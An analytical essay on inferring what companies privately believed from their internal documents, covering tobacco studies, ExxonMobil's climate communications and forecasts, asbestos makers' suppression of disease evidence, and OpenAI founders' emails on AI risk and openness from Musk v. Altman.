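In 2005 one of the field's five most published authors reviewed how others had used the tobacco industry's internal documents. She searched Medline, the database of medical journals, for the years 1995 to 2004 and found 1,766 papers on the tobacco industry, 173 of which cited at least one internal document. She read each of the 173 repeatedly and coded what its authors reported about their purpose, sources, searching, analysis and limitations.

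The documents were the main subject of 110 of the papers. The other 63 were about something else, often a survey or a literature review, and usually cited one or two documents. About three quarters of these 63 used documents in the introduction or discussion to support a point. Just over half used a few documents to make a sweeping statement about "the industry", sometimes treating a single quotation as evidence of how every company behaved.

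Even among the 110 papers mainly about documents, only about half gave any account of how the documents were analysed, under a definition the reviewer called extremely generous. About 80% described the search, and a third mentioned some limitation. She thought many authors assumed that the documents were easy to interpret once found. But she was reviewing only what authors reported, and some may have read carefully without describing how. Reporting also improved over the decade. Still, a reader of the weaker papers could not tell whether a quotation was typical of the company's files or the worst line in them.

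The menthol researchers were unusually open about how they chose quotations. They identified their themes first, then cited the documents that illustrated them best, leaving out others that made the same points less eloquently. This is reasonable, but it means published quotations will tend to be blunter than the files as a whole.

### Where the inference goes wrong

A memo's value as evidence of a company's beliefs depends on who received it and what they did next. The simplest error is to treat one employee's memo as company policy. In the late 1970s an Exxon scientist, James Black, presented projections of global warming to the company's management committee, so the people in charge at least heard them. If nobody knows who read a memo, it is evidence at most of what its author thought.

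Hindsight is hard to avoid when reading old documents. Exxon wrote in a 1982 briefing that there was "currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming". This looks like denial today, but many scientists would have accepted it then, and Exxon estimated in the same briefing that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. Readers who know how things turned out also tend to treat a good guess as knowledge, which can make a company look guiltier than it was.

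An internal Exxon study from 1979 mentions "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", and later accounts often quote the phrase as something the company knew. Supran and Oreskes (2017) print the longer passage in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. It begins "The most widely held theory is that", and elsewhere the writer warns of "great uncertainty" in the climate models. The passage is still good evidence that Exxon staff took the danger seriously. But it reports what most scientists thought, and the short quotation makes it look like the company's own conclusion.

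Researchers also have to allow for papers that lawyers withheld or staff destroyed. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's international lobbying bodies, treats its findings as conservative because the companies had a history of destroying documents. That is fair for a list of what the lobbying bodies did, since missing files could only make the list longer. Inferences about beliefs are less safe, because a missing reply might have disagreed with the surviving memo. This is less of a concern after a long trial, in which the company could have produced such a reply, than after a leak.

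### Counting what ExxonMobil wrote

Supran and Oreskes, who worked in Harvard's history of science department, tried counting documents because reading and quoting them can't establish how typical each one is. They collected 187 documents on climate change from Exxon, Mobil and the company formed when the two merged in 1999. These included 36 "advertorials" from The New York Times, which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles. The company had challenged critics to read its documents and make up their own minds, and had itself offered 22 of the 32 internal papers in the collection, though journalists had already published most of those 22.

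The researchers looked in each document for text that acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans, then rated the whole document as taking no position, acknowledging, doubting, or doing both. They excused doubts that were reasonable when the document appeared. They counted doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable up to 1990 and doubt about the human cause as reasonable up to 1995, the years the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion.

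One of the two coded everything, and both independently coded a random 36 documents as a check. They gave the same overall rating 89% of the time. Because coders will sometimes agree by luck, they also reported Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. They scored 0.85, which is high.

| Type of document | Dates | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
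|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 1977–1995 | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position on human-caused climate change, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public. They added that it had not suppressed its research, since its scientists published regularly. But those papers typically had perhaps tens or hundreds of readers, while the advertorials had millions.

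The 80% for internal papers depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without it, 3 of the 18 internal papers (17%) only acknowledge human-caused warming, 11 (61%) both acknowledge and doubt it, and 4 (22%) only doubt it. The rule is a sensible precaution against hindsight, but it also makes the private papers look more certain than they were. It is fairer to say, as the researchers do elsewhere in the paper, that the company's internal discussion was mixed and the advertorials gave only the doubting side. That is still a serious charge, but it differs from the charge that staff were sure of human-caused warming in private while the company denied it in public.

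Another weakness is that all but two of the internal papers are from before the UN panel's 1990 report, whereas the advertorials began in 1989 and nine of the doubting ones appeared in 1997 alone. The study therefore has very little direct evidence of what executives privately believed when they paid for the advertorials. Peer-reviewed papers from the same years partly fill the gap. However, Haroon Kheshgi, the company's leading climate author, co-wrote 52 of the 72, so they are good evidence of what he thought but much weaker evidence of what the executives thought.

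The best single comparison is between two Mobil documents. In 1995 Mobil helped write an internal primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. The primer rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. In 1997 Mobil told readers in an advertorial, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". Someone at Mobil had better information than the advertorial gave, but the primer alone does not show that whoever approved the advertorial had read it.

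The results are less clear on whether climate change would be serious. Of the 17 internal papers that took a position on this, 6 acknowledged that the effects would be harmful and 8 expressed both acknowledgement and doubt. Of the 21 advertorials that took a position, 13 expressed only doubt. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the four types of document about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The gap was wide again on whether the problem could be solved, which 64% of all the advertorials doubted, compared with 9% of the internal papers.

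### Scoring the company's forecasts

Some of the documents contained graphs of future warming, which researchers can check against what happened. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined the 32 internal papers and 72 peer-reviewed publications and found 16 temperature projections in 12 of them. Seven of those 12 documents were internal memos from 1977 to 1985. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, typically with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from elsewhere.

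They digitised the graphs and compared each projection with the temperatures observed from its publication up to 2019, or up to its final year if that came sooner. One test compared the rate of warming over time. But a forecaster can get the temperature right by luck, for instance by expecting too much carbon dioxide and too little warming from it. A second test therefore compared warming with the change in "forcing", the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre:

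implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly the warming a doubling would bring. If a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the researchers calculated the forcing as 5.35 × ln(new level ÷ old level), which gives 3.7 for a doubling.

A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero. By these tests, 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government models of the period. A forecast with wide error bars passes more easily, so the researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than predicting no warming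 scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67 to 75%.

The impressive accuracy of these numbers is not itself evidence of belief, because nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known that the forecast would come true. Better evidence is that its scientists produced the projections and that the 1982 briefing containing one of them circulated widely among managers. The scores are more useful for assessing the company's later attacks on climate models. When Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive, dismissed the models as "not competent" in 2013, three decades of temperature records supported the company's own early projections. He may not have known about those projections, but his company was in a good position to check.

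The 2023 study's scores also support part of ExxonMobil's defence, quoted in the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. Unlike the tobacco companies with light cigarettes, ExxonMobil seems to have known only about as much as everyone else in the field. If it hid what it knew about the hazard, it did so by publicly casting doubt on what its scientists accepted.

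### The critique that ExxonMobil paid for

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, who had written a textbook on content analysis, to review the 2017 study. She concluded that it lacked "reliability, validity, objectivity, generalizability and replicability". According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, one of her main complaints was that the coders were not blind. The investigators and an affiliated graduate student decided whether a document expressed doubt, and they knew what the study was testing and had long been active in public communication about climate change.

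InsideSources reports two further objections, that the researchers chose their documents improperly and that content analysis cannot show how a statement affected the public. Swarup (2020), an ExxonMobil vice-president, also criticized the selection in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, arguing that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials. He also accused the researchers of obscuring the fact that Exxon and Mobil had been separate companies.

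Supran and Oreskes had a good answer to criticism of how they selected advertorials. Most had nothing to do with climate, so a study of climate statements was bound to leave them out. They also searched more widely for *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). Eight assistants helped to sift 1,448 advertisements, and Supran and Oreskes coded the 267 that might be relevant. Between 1989 and 2004, 28 of the 39 that took a position (72%) expressed only doubt, down from 81% in the smaller sample. The share was 51% over the whole period from 1972 to 2009, partly because later advertorials talked about reducing emissions and so implied that the problem was real. The original finding therefore held in a slightly weaker form for the years it covered.

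The complaint that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies had more substance. Most of the early internal papers were Exxon's, while Mobil had paid for the advertorials before the merger, and a company can't be insincere about something that only its competitor knew. Supran and Oreskes replied partly that the merged company inherited responsibility for both, which may be right in law but doesn't show what people at either company believed. Their better reply was new evidence about Mobil. A 1983 Mobil status report described possible warming of 3 to 6°F from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and possible flooding of coastal cities, but noted considerable uncertainty. The merged company also ran its own advertorials expressing doubt, including one in 2000 that called climate models "unreliable".

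Supran and Oreskes (2020) did not deal with blind coding in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. They point out that the company paid Neuendorf and commissioned her report for use against lawsuits, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. These are reasons to read her report warily, but she was right about blind coding. Supran and Oreskes's high agreement with each other does little to rule out bias, because people with the same views can make the same mistakes. Bias is unlikely to have produced the whole gap between 12% and 80%, given how plainly many of the advertorials expressed doubt. But it could have affected the borderline cases, and outsiders could test this by recoding the documents with the dates, names and letterheads removed.

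Neuendorf was also right that counting words cannot show that readers formed false beliefs. Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment in which a real ExxonMobil advertorial affected how important people thought an issue was, which is not quite the same as giving them a false belief. But the objection has little bearing on a company's sincerity, because an advertisement that fooled nobody could still be an attempt to deceive.

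ExxonMobil and its critics also accused each other of quoting selectively. Oreskes and Supran complained in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that the company had answered their analysis of 187 documents with a handful of sentences from two advertorials, both already in their sample.

### What a study of AI companies would need

An equivalent study of AI companies would need several things that the ExxonMobil researchers lacked or could do without:

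- Internal messages, board papers and drafts of public statements from more than one company, with a record of who released them and how they chose them.
- Public and private statements by the same people from the same months. Comparing a researcher's old memo with a chief executive's latest speech would repeat the problem with the ExxonMobil dates.
- Codes for how likely the writer thinks a catastrophe is, and how soon. A scale that runs from acknowledgement to doubt would catch a company that understates the danger but not one that overstates it.
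- A rule, fixed in advance, for what an informed person could reasonably have believed at each date. This would be harder than for climate change, because experts still disagree widely about catastrophic AI risk.
- Coders with no stake in the answer, who don't know which company a passage came from or whether it was public.
- Internal forecasts that have already come due, such as what a model would be able to do by a certain date. Researchers could score these much as they scored Exxon's graphs, though they could not do the same with a forecast of extinction.

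## What the asbestos letters and reports showed

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid, and manufacturers once used it widely in insulation, brakes and cloth. Breathing its dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Tweedale and Hansen (1998), in *Protecting the Workers*, estimated that the three diseases were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain in the 1990s. The asbestos companies' letters and reports mostly show executives trying to keep discussion of these diseases out of print, whereas the tobacco companies publicly denied that their product was harmful.

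### What was already in print

In *Too little, too late?*, Bartrip (1998) traces the first British warning about asbestos to the women factory inspectors' report for 1898. One inspector described the "sharp, glass-like, jagged" particles and their injurious effects. Such references were rare and brief. The following year's discussion took up fewer than six lines in a 536-page volume.

In 1924 the British Medical Journal published William Cooke's paper on the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of an asbestos factory in Rochdale. Four years later, a case in a Glasgow hospital prompted the factory inspectorate to begin an inquiry. Edward Merewether, one of the inspectorate's doctors, surveyed 363 workers and concluded in 1930 that breathing the dust for years caused serious scarring of the lungs, which could disable and kill. Regulations covering the dustiest parts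 of the factories followed in 1931.

Americans could read about the disease too. According to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, a radiology journal in 1918 described X-ray changes in 15 people exposed to asbestos, and insurers soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers. The Journal of the American Medical Association ran an editorial on asbestosis in January 1928. By 1935, then, asbestos executives could not have hoped to hide the disease from doctors.

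Much less was known about cancer. Lynch and Smith (1935) described a lung cancer in a patient with asbestosis and found no earlier report of one in an asbestos worker. Few people took notice, according to the 1975 lecture *Pott and the prospects for prevention*. Suspicion grew in 1949, when Merewether reported lung cancer in 31 of 235 post-mortems on people with asbestosis (13.2%), compared with 1.3% in people with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that heavily exposed workers at one factory had died of lung cancer at ten times the normal rate. Researchers did not establish the link with mesothelioma until the 1960s.

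### Sumner Simpson's letters

Sumner Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American asbestos manufacturer. In the autumn of 1935 he corresponded with Vandiver Brown, the attorney for Johns-Manville, a larger manufacturer, about a trade magazine called *Asbestos*. Its publisher had reminded Simpson that she had often suggested running something on asbestosis and efforts to reduce it. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing," she wrote, and the magazine had complied. The law firm Baron & Budd, which represents people with asbestos diseases, dates her letter to 1939, but it is usually dated to September 1935, just before Simpson wrote to Brown.

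On 1 October Simpson told Brown, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". *Five Decades of Deceit*, a page on a lawyers' website, gives a longer extract but wrongly calls Simpson the president of Johns-Manville. In the extract, he mentions several articles about asbestosis in British trade magazines and adds that *Asbestos*, the American trade's own magazine, had been "very decent" about not reprinting them. Brown agreed that it was best for asbestosis to "receive the minimum of publicity", as quoted in *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, from the podcast *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*.

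The letters are good evidence that the two men wanted silence and that Brown believed the disease was real, since he would hardly have wanted to limit publicity about a disease he thought imaginary. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous either man thought asbestos was. Someone who blamed a few careless factories for all the trouble might also have wanted to keep it out of the magazine, because publicity would bring lawsuits. In the first American asbestos lawsuit, which began in 1929, eleven workers shared a $30,000 settlement, and according to the podcast, their lawyer had to give up asbestos cases for good.

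Baron & Budd make the publisher's letter sound worse than it is. They paraphrase it as a promise that references to asbestosis "would be eliminated or reduced", but the passage they quote describes people working to eliminate or reduce the disease itself. So Simpson had turned down coverage that might have made the industry look responsible, which suggests that he objected to any mention of the disease, however reassuring.

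The firm also cites a 1941 letter as proof that Brown was cavalier. In it he told Simpson that many subscribers would probably dislike an article on the subject, and mentioned the "ostrich-like attitude" of some members of the industry. That reads more like a complaint about his colleagues than a defence of them. He saw that they were avoiding the subject, but he went along with it.

Simpson's company kept the correspondence, and lawyers for sick workers obtained it through discovery in 1977. Until then, manufacturers could argue fairly easily that they had not understood the danger before medical research revealed it in the 1960s. The letters made that argument very hard to maintain, at least for asbestosis.

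### The Saranac experiments

In 1936 several asbestos companies jointly hired the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York, which had facilities for exposing animals to dust, to study asbestos. They renewed the contract every year for a decade. The laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, could not publish his results without the companies' permission. This account comes from Gerrit Schepers, a South African doctor who studied at the laboratory in 1949 and later ran it. In *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995), Schepers also published Gardner's handwritten notes, which a court had entrusted to him.

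In one experiment, Gardner's mice breathed the dust of chrysotile, the most common kind of asbestos. He recorded tumours in 9 of 11 mice (81.8%), about six times the usual rate for that kind of mouse in his laboratory. He reported the figure to Johns-Manville in 1943.

Gardner's notes do not clearly support Schepers's reading that most of the tumours were malignant. One mouse had a large lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen, and another had tumours throughout its abdomen. Gardner put question marks against two others and called one growth "debatable". He described most of the rest as adenomas, which are benign. He had no control group, meaning unexposed mice kept at the same time under the same conditions, so his "six times" came from comparing his mice with those from other experiments. Gardner knew this was a weakness and applied to the National Cancer Institute for money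 to repeat the work with a control group and with mice less prone to cancer.

The epidemiologist Philip Enterline later argued that Gardner would not have applied for the money if he had believed his own finding. Schepers replies, correctly, that scientists often follow up results they believe. The application suggests that Gardner took the tumours seriously but did not consider the question settled.

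Gardner died in 1946 without publishing. The following January, the sponsoring companies met and agreed that nothing from the research would be published without their consent. Baron & Budd quote wording that barred "any objectionable material" from a publication and gave "any relation between asbestos and cancer" as an example.

By September 1948 the laboratory had a report ready, called "Asbestos Pneumoconiosis", and Brown sent copies to the sponsors with his comments. One reply survives in full, a letter marked confidential and dated 28 October from an executive at the asbestos company Keasbey & Mattison (1948). He fully agreed with Brown and wrote that the report was "the property of those who advanced the funds" and should cover only animals. He considered the tumour experiments inconclusive and wanted the whole paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (an abnormal growth) taken out. He accepted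 an invitation to discuss the report over lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom on 11 November. The sponsors finally agreed that "the reference to cancer and tumors should be deleted". Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, published the asbestos research in 1951 without mentioning the cancers in the mice.

"Inconclusive" was a fair description of results from eleven mice without a control group, and the executive may have meant it. But the sponsors had already ruled out any mention of cancer in January 1947, more than a year and a half before this report existed. They had called such material objectionable, which is a complaint about its effects, not its accuracy. If they had only doubted the evidence, they could have asked for a sentence explaining the doubt.

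The executive showed no doubt about asbestosis. He copied out the report's conclusion that long fibres probably caused the disease by irritating the lung, and listed it among the most significant points. The letter suggests that he believed asbestos scarred the lungs, that he did not know whether it caused cancer, and that he did not want anyone outside the group to consider whether it did.

The rest of Schepers's account relies more on his memory of events about 45 years earlier. He says that in 1949 he found the slides of the mouse tumours at the laboratory, along with a file on eleven Quebec asbestos workers with cancer, two of them with mesothelioma. He told two doctors who ran clinics for the Quebec mines about all this. They were astonished, because they knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers. The mining association's lawyer, Ivan Sabourin, later told Schepers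 that he had hand-delivered the eleven cases to Gardner and had since collected more among retired men. If this is right, the doctors could sincerely have said they saw no cancer problem, while the lawyer held evidence they had never seen.

When Schepers returned to Saranac, the mouse slides were missing from the files. Brown asked him to withdraw a report he had written for the South African government, then flew to South Africa to try to get it back. Schepers infers that the companies would not have reacted like this to a few benign growths in mice. But they might have, because Quebec's miners had begun to demand compensation for lung cancer, and a lawyer in Brown's position would worry about a damaging report whether or not he thought it was correct.

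The laboratory eventually ran the larger experiment that Gardner had designed. After 14 months, 9.5% of 179 exposed mice had lung tumours, compared with 5.5% of 181 unexposed ones (about 17 mice against 10), a difference that chance could easily produce. By the time all the mice had died, the laboratory's statistician calculated that the exposed ones had developed tumours at 5.7 times the rate of the others. Schepers could not check what kind of tumours they were, because Vorwald had taken the slides to another university. Schepers urged Vorwald to publish the results, but Vorwald never did.

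### Silence compared with denial

The cigarette makers made hundreds of public statements that can be compared with their private ones. The asbestos papers allow far fewer comparisons because the companies said so little in public. Keeping asbestosis out of a magazine was not lying in Jennifer Lackey's sense. The 1951 paper comes closer because it left out the tumours found in the Saranac experiments. A scientist would naturally assume that an account of the experiments included anything so important, so the omission gave a false impression even if every sentence was true.

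It also matters who was kept uninformed. A doctor in 1935 could look up asbestosis in a library, but a worker in an insulation factory probably would not have. Customers who bought asbestos products might not even have known to ask about the risk. In 1948, for example, the Saranac Laboratory told the manufacturer Owens-Illinois that dust from its insulation, Kaylo, could cause asbestosis. According to Baron & Budd, the company did not tell its customers. Schepers and his colleagues published the animal results in a medical journal seven years later, in 1955.

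On cancer, the companies withheld evidence that even specialists lacked. In October 1948, Merewether's post-mortem figures were still a few months from publication, and the medical literature contained little more than scattered cases. Gardner's mouse results would have given other scientists a reason to look for a link between asbestos and cancer, though they would not have proved one.

### Charles Roemer's recollection

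One of the most shocking statements attributed to an asbestos executive comes from testimony rather than a document. In 1984, Charles Roemer, who had worked for the asbestos company Unarco, testified about a meeting in the early 1940s between Unarco officials and two Johns-Manville executives, Vandiver Brown and the company's president, Lewis Brown. According to Roemer, one of the Browns called Unarco's managers fools for telling employees that they had asbestosis. Roemer recalled asking whether he would let them work until they dropped dead, and being told, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way."

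This is much weaker evidence than Simpson's letters. Roemer was describing a conversation from about forty years earlier, and nobody seems to have written it down at the time. He began with "I'll never forget", but people can be certain of a vivid memory and still have the words wrong, especially if they have told the story often. In the passage usually quoted, he does not specify which Brown made the first remark, which matters because the president's opinion would reveal more about the company than the lawyer's. The reply might also have been a grim joke. A reader who doubted that Johns-Manville's leaders were indifferent to their workers' deaths should become only slightly less doubtful on this testimony alone.

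The less dramatic part of Roemer's story is easier to believe. Other witnesses and records could confirm whether Unarco told its sick employees that they were ill, and Brown's disapproval would fit his known preference for silence. A 1949 report from inside Johns-Manville also gives the story some support. In it, Kenneth Smith, one of the two Quebec doctors whom Schepers met, advised against telling men that their X-rays showed asbestosis while they were still fit to work. He thought they would live more peacefully without knowing, and that the company would benefit from their experience. So the policy Roemer described probably existed, at least at one site, but Smith's report does not show that anyone at the top of the company explained it as Roemer remembered.

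In 1966 E. A. Martin, the director of purchases at Bendix, which used asbestos, wrote of people who had lived well while handling the material, "why not die from it". The remark doesn't depend on a witness's memory, but it is still hard to interpret. Martin was one purchasing manager being flippant, or possibly bitter, though Baron & Budd presents his remark as summing up the whole industry's attitude. The remark is much better evidence that people in the trade knew asbestos could kill than of what Bendix's directors thought about it.

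### The historians' dispute

Most historians of asbestos think that the companies understood the danger long before they acted on it. Barry Castleman, who wrote a standard work on the medical and legal history, has been the most prominent American to argue this. Geoffrey Tweedale has made a similar case about Britain, and Jock McCulloch about mining in southern Africa. Tweedale and McCulloch also wrote *Defending the Indefensible*, a history of the worldwide industry. *The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991) likewise concluded that the American industry and many of its insurers "systematically developed and then suppressed" evidence on cancer.

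Peter Bartrip, a British historian, thinks hindsight has misled his colleagues, and his 1998 article makes a good case for this about British regulation before 1931. Castleman implied that the inspectors of 1898 singled out asbestos as especially dangerous, but Bartrip found that it was one of four dusty trades they discussed. The British industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921. Asbestosis develops slowly and looks like tuberculosis, and many workers left before they became ill. When inspectors looked into asbestos in 1917, they found no new evidence against it. Reading the early warnings side by side can easily suggest an alarm that nobody felt at the time.

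The argument does not apply well to the American letters. They show without hindsight that Simpson knew about asbestosis in 1935 and that the Saranac sponsors knew about the tumours in 1948, because the correspondents were discussing how to keep both quiet. Bartrip's later book on the United States, *Beyond the Factory Gates*, also examines the government, the unions and the US Navy, the main buyer of asbestos insulation. They may well deserve some of the blame for the deaths, but that is not evidence about what Simpson and Brown believed.

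The Saranac papers prove that companies manipulated the scientific literature on asbestos and cancer, but not that the question was settled in the 1940s. Gardner himself wanted a better experiment. The sponsors seem to have hidden evidence about a question that was still open, and this helped keep it open. Some of the companies' critics therefore go too far. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* argues that there was never a legitimate scientific dispute about asbestos and cancer, only manipulation of the literature by companies.

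Writers on both sides have had ties to people with an interest in the answer. In *Report of Barry I. Castleman*, Castleman sets out his qualifications for an asbestos lawsuit, one of many in which he has been an expert witness. In *Rejoinder*, Bartrip acknowledges that Turner & Newall, Britain's largest asbestos company, gave him support and unrestricted access to its archive. He defends the company's record, pointing out that it assisted with important research, including Doll's 1955 study. The company's critics reply that asbestos companies also hindered research.

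The British debate is still partly about what people knew. Bartrip cites official figures showing that fewer asbestos factory workers died in the first 25 years of regulation, and his critics object that the figures missed many deaths. He concedes that the critics are probably right, but asks whether anyone at the time knew it or should have known. Merewether was confident that very few deaths from asbestosis went unnoticed. Simpson's letters can't settle this, since they come from a different company in a different country. Settling it would take equally frank letters from Turner & Newall's own directors.

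## Emails, diaries and memos from AI companies

The nearest thing AI companies have to Sumner Simpson's letters is a set of papers from a quarrel among OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk started OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, nobody has made findings about these papers as Judge Kessler did about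 the tobacco companies' files.

### What came out, and who chose it

The court papers in Musk v. Altman include emails, text messages, notes of calls, corporate documents, sworn depositions and pages from Brockman's private journal. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes the trial exhibits one by one, including a photograph that seems to show Nvidia's chief executive delivering a supercomputer. OpenAI had already published some of the emails in blog posts in March and December 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts these in order with others from the court papers and marks the ones that OpenAI released. The journal appeared in public court filings in January 2026, as Swift (2026) reported in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*.

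In nearly every case one side of the lawsuit chose what to show, whereas the tobacco companies had to publish everything Minnesota had obtained from them. That choice can matter a lot. For example, Musk's lawyers quoted notes of a September 2017 call to show that he wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the lines around the phrase, in which Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. The longer extract is fairer to what he said, but OpenAI chose where it started and stopped.

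The lawyers on both sides were mostly looking for evidence about money, promises and control. The founders' views on human extinction tend to come up in passing, so the lawyers are less likely to have picked those remarks for effect. Musk is a partial exception, since it suited him to show that his fears were real.

### What the founders feared at the start

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. In a blog essay, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He did not expect the machine to be malicious. It might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands, and he thought that surviving its development might not be possible. (*Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 &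 2*, which reprints the essay, supplies the date.)

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". On 24 June he proposed a lab in which "safety should be a first-class requirement". That October he suggested a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he wanted the bylaws to require the directors' consent before the lab released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

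The emails are consistent with the essay and, if anything, calmer in tone. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because Altman was seeking backing from a man who already feared AI. Someone who privately thought the danger overblown could also have promised to take safety seriously to please such a donor. The essay was public, but it was not written for that kind of reader, so it may be the better evidence.

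As the sales-pitch theory would predict, the June email also shows Altman planning the timing of a public warning for effect. He and Musk had apparently been planning a letter calling for AI regulation. Altman proposed holding it back until the lab was going, then releasing it with a message that "now that we are doing this" he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would then support it. People also time warnings they believe in, but the email does show that he was thinking about presentation from the beginning.

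Musk said much the same about AI risk in private as in public. *Superintelligence FAQ* notes that he publicly called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to research on the danger. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman, in slightly more hedged terms, that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief", and he offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla. Musk later gave OpenAI $38 million over several years. That money is evidence that he meant what he said, though weaker evidence after he began negotiating in 2017 for most of the shares in a for-profit successor.

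Much of Musk's fear was that someone else would win. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Testifying ten years later, he said that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for siding with humans, according to Fortune (2026).

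### Openness in public and in private

The founders' public and private words differ most on openness. When Altman and Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015, they presented sharing AI widely as a safeguard. Altman said in an interview that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor. The blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted the interview and attacked the idea, and a few weeks later someone emailed Musk a link to it.

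Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016. He summarised the argument, which concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities increase very suddenly. If that can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer, although sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

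Within a month of the launch, two of the founders privately agreed by email that their public argument for openness would eventually stop applying, and at least one of them valued openness as a way to hire people. On this point they were understating a danger in their own plan. The email is also good evidence that Sutskever took the hard-takeoff scenario seriously, since he was willing to reverse the company's policy because of it.

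They soon shared the reservation with others. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in draft answers to a Wired fact-checker that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". His answers did not mention recruitment. The draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company planned to release in April 2018, said that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

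### "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies"

Brockman wrote the bluntest sentence about extinction in the emails. On 31 January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into the problem of controlling AI, and do better than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The draft Charter that Altman sent Musk two months later expresses the same concern more softly. It warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and does not mention anyone dying. This is a small example of a public warning being milder than the private worry behind it. Jacob Coxon has alleged the same of Anthropic's executives.

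But Brockman put that sentence under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". He listed ways to keep it, including safety work, staying a nonprofit if possible, and being "perceived as" a place that provides a public good. So he treated safety both as a condition of survival and as an asset to the company. He was also writing to Musk, a funder who had complained that afternoon that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure". That gave him a reason to write what would persuade Musk, though he may also have meant it.

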